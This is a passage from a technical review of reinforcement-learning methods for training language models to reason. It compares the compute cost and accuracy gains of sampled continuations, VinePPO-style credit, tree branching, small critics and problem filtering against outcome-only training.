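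A solution may also contain only true steps without showing how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning short at every token and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If it barely changes, the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with outcome rewards only. In 19 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and in 17, another model became less able to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding rewards for both properties improved both while matching the accuracy of outcome-only training. These rewards don't check whether each step is true, so they would complement a step judge rather than replace it.

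## Is intermediate feedback worth its compute?

A trainer that samples continuations of partial solutions could use the same tokens to sample additional full solutions. Many comparisons give both methods the same number of updates or solutions, so they don't count the compute used to sample the continuations.

### What continuations cost

Suppose the trainer cuts each solution at five evenly spaced points and samples four continuations from each point. A continuation is half as long as a solution on average, so the 20 continuations contain as many tokens as ten solutions and make up 91% of all generated tokens. With one continuation per point, the share is still 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

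VinePPO uses more compute because it samples nine continuations at every step boundary. A ten-step solution has nine boundaries before its end, so VinePPO samples 81 continuations, which contain about as much text as 40 full solutions. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles both the number of continuations and their length, so the compute roughly quadruples. If the trainer instead cuts each solution at a fixed number of points, the number of continuations per solution stays the same at any length.

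Branches add less compute overall if the policy also trains on them. With forks at the midpoint, the trees in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* produce 12 finished solutions while generating only as much text as eight separate ones. This reduction depends on prefix caching, which reuses stored results for the shared opening so that the software generates only the new text. Prefix caching doesn't reduce the compute for the update, because the trainer processes all 12 solutions separately, including the repeated openings.

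Some tokens also take more time than others. The software generates continuations in large, efficient batches, and the trainer doesn't compute updates from any it discards. Singh and colleagues recorded where the time went when Qwen2.5-1.5B generated 12.25 million tokens with each method. The table shows seconds on one H200, a data-centre GPU.

| Method | Writing solutions | Computing step credit | Updating the policy | Total |
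|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 604 | 0 | 940 | 1,552 |
| Four continuations per cut | 53 | 357 | 80 | 491 |
| One continuation per cut | 168 | 292 | 261 | 723 |
| Small critic | 607 | 366 | 948 | 1,929 |

An update with four continuations per cut used about 12 times as many tokens as an outcome-only update but took only about four times as long. Sampled continuations therefore look worse when methods are compared at equal tokens than at equal time.

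### What the extra tokens have to buy

Credit by value leaves the policy's goal unchanged. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that if a trainer rewards each step by its advantage, measured under any fixed policy, the best policy is the same as with rewards for final outcomes. Credit from the policy's own values gives the same expected update as outcome-only training, so the main benefit of sampled continuations is a less noisy update. But sampling more solutions also reduces noise, and averaging over eleven times as many would cut the variance to an eleventh.

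Their main theorem states that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more solutions than learning from step rewards. This doesn't settle whether continuations are worth their compute, because the theorem counts only solutions and takes step rewards as given, leaving out the compute needed to produce them. The polynomial factor could also be well above or well below eleven.

The theorem also assumes that the data cover the steps of a better policy, which is a hard condition for language models to meet. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so covering the last step of a good solution means covering the entire solution, unless the model generalizes from similar texts. The theorem therefore gives little support for outcome-only training on problems that the policy almost never solves. Sampled continuations don't help much on these problems either, because most of them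 also fail.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by comparing each method's update with a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy, then calculating how much one step of the best possible size would gain. The update with four continuations per cut was 1.56 times as efficient as the outcome-only update but used about 11 times as many tokens, so it was only 0.145 times as efficient per token.

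Using more continuations per cut barely helped. In a second measurement, going from one continuation to 16 raised efficiency per update from 1.55 to 1.69 times that of outcome-only training, but lowered efficiency per token from 0.45 to 0.04 times. One continuation per cut was therefore the most efficient per token, though still less efficient than outcome-only training.

### Results at equal updates, tokens and time

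Singh and colleagues then tested this in training, as part of a project with 1,668 runs and 1,468 GPU-hours. They used MATH problems with numeric answers and six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, but kept these plans in their own files rather than a public registry. The token budget counted everything the model generated, including continuations and discarded solutions.

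In the first study, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with a Monte Carlo reward that added the change in estimated value across each of six segments to GRPO's advantage. With four continuations per cut to estimate value, the model scored 1.5 points higher than with outcome-only training after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of tokens. That token budget was enough for 50 updates with the Monte Carlo reward and 584 without it.

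A second study varied the number of continuations on twelve new seeds. The last three columns show the accuracy difference from outcome-only training in percentage points. The outcome-only runs averaged 599 updates.

| Continuations per cut | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

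The Monte Carlo reward trailed in every seed, both at equal tokens and at equal time. In smaller tests with four continuations and equal tokens, it trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K.

Part of this deficit may come from the optimizer. All the methods used Adam at the same learning rate, and Adam moves each parameter by roughly that rate per update, however precise the gradient estimate is. The Monte Carlo runs made a twelfth as many updates as the outcome-only runs, so they had much less opportunity to change the policy. They also trained on only about 400 problems, less than one pass through the 562-problem training set, while the outcome-only runs made about eight passes.

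A three-seed pilot supports this explanation. Taking four update steps from each batch raised accuracy with the Monte Carlo reward from 26.0% to 33.7%, but lowered it with the outcome-only reward from 40.8% to 34.9%, perhaps because the outcome-only runs already made plenty of updates. Less noisy updates might also allow a higher learning rate, but Singh and colleagues didn't tune the rate separately for each method. A rate ten times as high had harmed every method.

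### Reusing branches and allowing more time

These equal-time comparisons stop early, when the Monte Carlo runs exhaust their tokens. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study on the 1.5B model in which every method got at least as much time as outcome-only training needed to use its token budget, 1.29 hours on an A100 GPU. They also raised the length limit from 380 to 768 tokens, which cut off only 20% of the first solutions. The study included two variants that get more out of each sample:

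- A VinePPO-style variant used only changes in value as credit and took four clipped update steps from each batch.
- Continuation reuse sampled two continuations from each cut and also trained on them, comparing each with its sibling.

The table shows the difference from outcome-only training over eight seeds, in percentage points.

| Method | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −6.6 | −3.3 |
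| One continuation per cut | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style variant | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Continuation reuse | −4.6 | −5.2 |

No variant beat outcome-only training, but two came close. With one continuation per cut, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a 2.8-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. On average, this variant took a quarter longer to reach the accuracy that outcome-only training had at 1.29 hours. The VinePPO-style variant learned fastest at first but levelled off at about 45%, while outcome-only training reached 46.7%.

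Continuation reuse did worst at equal time because its updates were slow. Each solution came with ten continuations, and the trainer processed each one together with its opening, so it handled eleven sequences per solution instead of one. Updates took 45 seconds per iteration, compared with 6 for outcome-only training. Software that processed each shared opening only once could reduce the text in the update by almost half, since the solution and its ten continuations contain about six solutions' worth of distinct text.

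### A critic without continuations

Singh and colleagues' small critic needs no continuations. It is a linear regression on the policy's internal activity, which the trainer refits at every iteration on earlier solutions. Its predictions were much less accurate than estimates from four sampled continuations, with a mean squared error of 0.057 compared with 0.010. Always predicting the average value would give an error of 0.076.

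The critic was used in two ways. The first gave each segment extra credit equal to the predicted change in value. Over 24 seeds, this scored 0.4 points below outcome-only training at equal tokens, a difference that could be due to chance. The second subtracted the predicted value from the final reward and added the result to GRPO's advantage. This scored 0.7 points higher, but only at the final evaluation.

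Running and refitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time. With equal training time, the two versions trailed by 1.2 and 0.7 points. A more efficient implementation might remove these deficits, since most of the overhead comes from extracting the policy's internal activity and refitting the regression. Even with no overhead, the critic would add less than a point.

### Spending the compute on better problems

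A trainer can also use spare compute to choose which problems to train on. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate problems per iteration and used another small critic to predict the policy's success rate on each. They trained on the six with predicted rates closest to 50% and two chosen at random. Predicting the rates takes one pass over the text of the candidates and generates no tokens.

With the same number of tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B (54 seeds) and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). With the same amount of time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Picking eight of the same 24 candidate problems at random did not produce these gains, so they came from which problems the filter chose. Both models also improved on 1,543 test problems that no earlier study had used. The other four models showed no clear gain on the same training set.

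An increase in mixed groups, the usual reason given for choosing problems of middling difficulty, often came without an improvement in accuracy. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate. It helped mainly when the candidates were hard on average, with a mean predicted success below 50%, and in those cases it shifted training towards easier problems. When Singh and colleagues set it to select problems with a predicted success of 25%, the gains disappeared on both models. Predictions based on this explanation were correct in five of six preregistered tests, though four of those five were predictions of no gain.

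Dynamic sampling also looks worse when the budget includes the solutions it discards. With the two smaller Qwen3 models, it lost 1.8 points when the number of tokens was held equal.

The filter mostly sped up learning. With it, both models reached the final accuracy of outcome-only training using 22% fewer tokens. When Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long, the filter's lead over outcome-only training shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Tuning the learning rate helped outcome-only training about as much as the filter did. With Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised outcome-only accuracy by 1.9 points, level with the filter. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate was harmful, but a rate that started at double and fell gradually to zero brought accuracy within half a point of the filter's. Many reported gains from intermediate feedback are only one to three points, so an untuned baseline could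 account for much of them.

### Evidence for VinePPO and trees

VinePPO is the clearest case in which sampling continuations saved more time than it took. It reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times faster. But PPO relied on a poor critic. The comparison also doesn't show how GRPO would have done with as many tokens as VinePPO, because GRPO didn't get the extra tokens that VinePPO used for continuations.

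Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better to new problems. They consider this important because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce. If a trainer runs out of useful problems before running out of compute, using extra compute to assign credit more accurately within each solution can make sense, even when the method performs worse than others given the same number of tokens.

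Trees also find right answers more efficiently. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary parallel sampling with trees that forked either at random or at evenly spaced points. For the same number of generated tokens, both kinds of tree were more likely than parallel sampling to find at least one right solution, and evenly spaced forks did better than random ones.

This advantage depends on how much the opening determines the outcome. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the trainer has enough compute to generate eight solutions' worth of text. Eight separate solutions include at least one correct solution 34% of the time. The trainer could instead generate a tree of four openings, each half a solution long, with three endings per opening. If half of the policy's openings always fail and the others succeed 10% of the time, the tree contains a correct solution 44% of the time.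 If one opening in 20 always succeeds and the rest always fail, the tree contains a correct solution only 19% of the time, because it has four openings instead of eight.

Finding more right answers in a sampling test doesn't guarantee better training. DATPO and TreeRL beat unbranched training, but both comparisons held generation equal, but not total training time, and TreeRL's gain disappeared without its extra training solutions.

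Prefix caching may save less time than the token counts suggest. In the outcome-only runs by Singh and colleagues, writing solutions took 39% of the total time, so generating a third less text, as in the example with 12 solutions, would save at most about 13%. The saving would probably be larger for long solutions, because the model has to write tokens one after another but can process them in parallel during the update.

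### Why the results conflict

The comparisons hold different things equal:

| Comparison | Equal for both methods | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO and PPO | Solutions trained on | +1.2 to +4.9 |
| FR3E and GRPO++ | Training steps | +1.8 to +3.1 |
| TreeRL and unbranched training | Approximate generation cost | +1.3 to +2.9 |
| DATPO and GRPO | Approximate generated tokens | +1.2 to +1.7 |
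| VinePPO-style variant and GRPO | Training time | −1.1 |

Model size and solution length don't explain the conflict by themselves. VinePPO produced large gains with a 1.1B-parameter model, smaller than the 1.5B model used in most of the compute-matched tests of step rewards. VinePPO's solutions could have up to 1,024 tokens, not many more than the 768 allowed in the later tests by Singh and colleagues.

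How the baseline uses its tokens probably matters more. In the TreeRL comparison, the baseline used them for groups of 16 solutions, although larger groups improved single-answer accuracy only slightly in tests by Yu and colleagues. Singh and colleagues kept groups at eight and used the baseline's remaining tokens for more updates, which makes the baseline much stronger as long as further updates still help. If outcome-only training has already levelled off, extra tokens improve it little, and better credit assignment is more likely to outperform it.

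The variants in the compute-matched study also differ from VinePPO and TreeRL in cutting every solution at the same token positions, regardless of where its steps end. Many of those cuts may have fallen where the outcome was already settled. Singh and colleagues describe their variants as adaptations, so the results don't rule out gains from the published methods. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports that in TreeRL's sampling test, forks at surprising tokens beat random ones by 2.1 points in the rate of finding a right answer, with about 8% fewer tokens.

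This evidence doesn't settle whether intermediate feedback is worth its compute for reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens. Zhang expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as solutions get longer, while sampling more solutions with uniform credit may be better for short problems. This is plausible if the number of cuts stays fixed, because continuations then take the same share of the compute while the outcome-only update may become noisier.

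When Singh and colleagues raised the limit from 380 to 768 tokens, the Monte Carlo reward's deficit shrank from 14.3 to 6.6 points. But far fewer solutions hit the higher limit, so this is weak evidence about length itself. In *BRIAR*'s comparison, which allowed about 8,000 tokens, VinePPO's small lead over DAPO disappeared when DAPO got more compute.

### Published recipes and reporting

Two influential training recipes from 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO*, give every token of a solution the same credit. DeepSeek's objections to neural reward models don't apply to sampled continuations, so its recipe is little evidence about whether branching would be worth the compute at that scale.

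Papers often leave out the information needed to judge whether intermediate feedback is worth its compute. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment reported, 15 of them on reasoning and the rest mostly on agents. Forty compared their method with a baseline that assigned credit to whole solutions or attempts. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, while 21 matched them partly and matching did not apply to the other two. Twenty-one papers quantified the extra compute their method used, two gave an indirect measure, 12 described it only in words, and six did not report it.

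The 42 papers were not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the field as a whole. The audit records what authors reported, so a missing figure doesn't mean a method uses a lot of compute or is ineffective. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training runs to measure how much the results varied.
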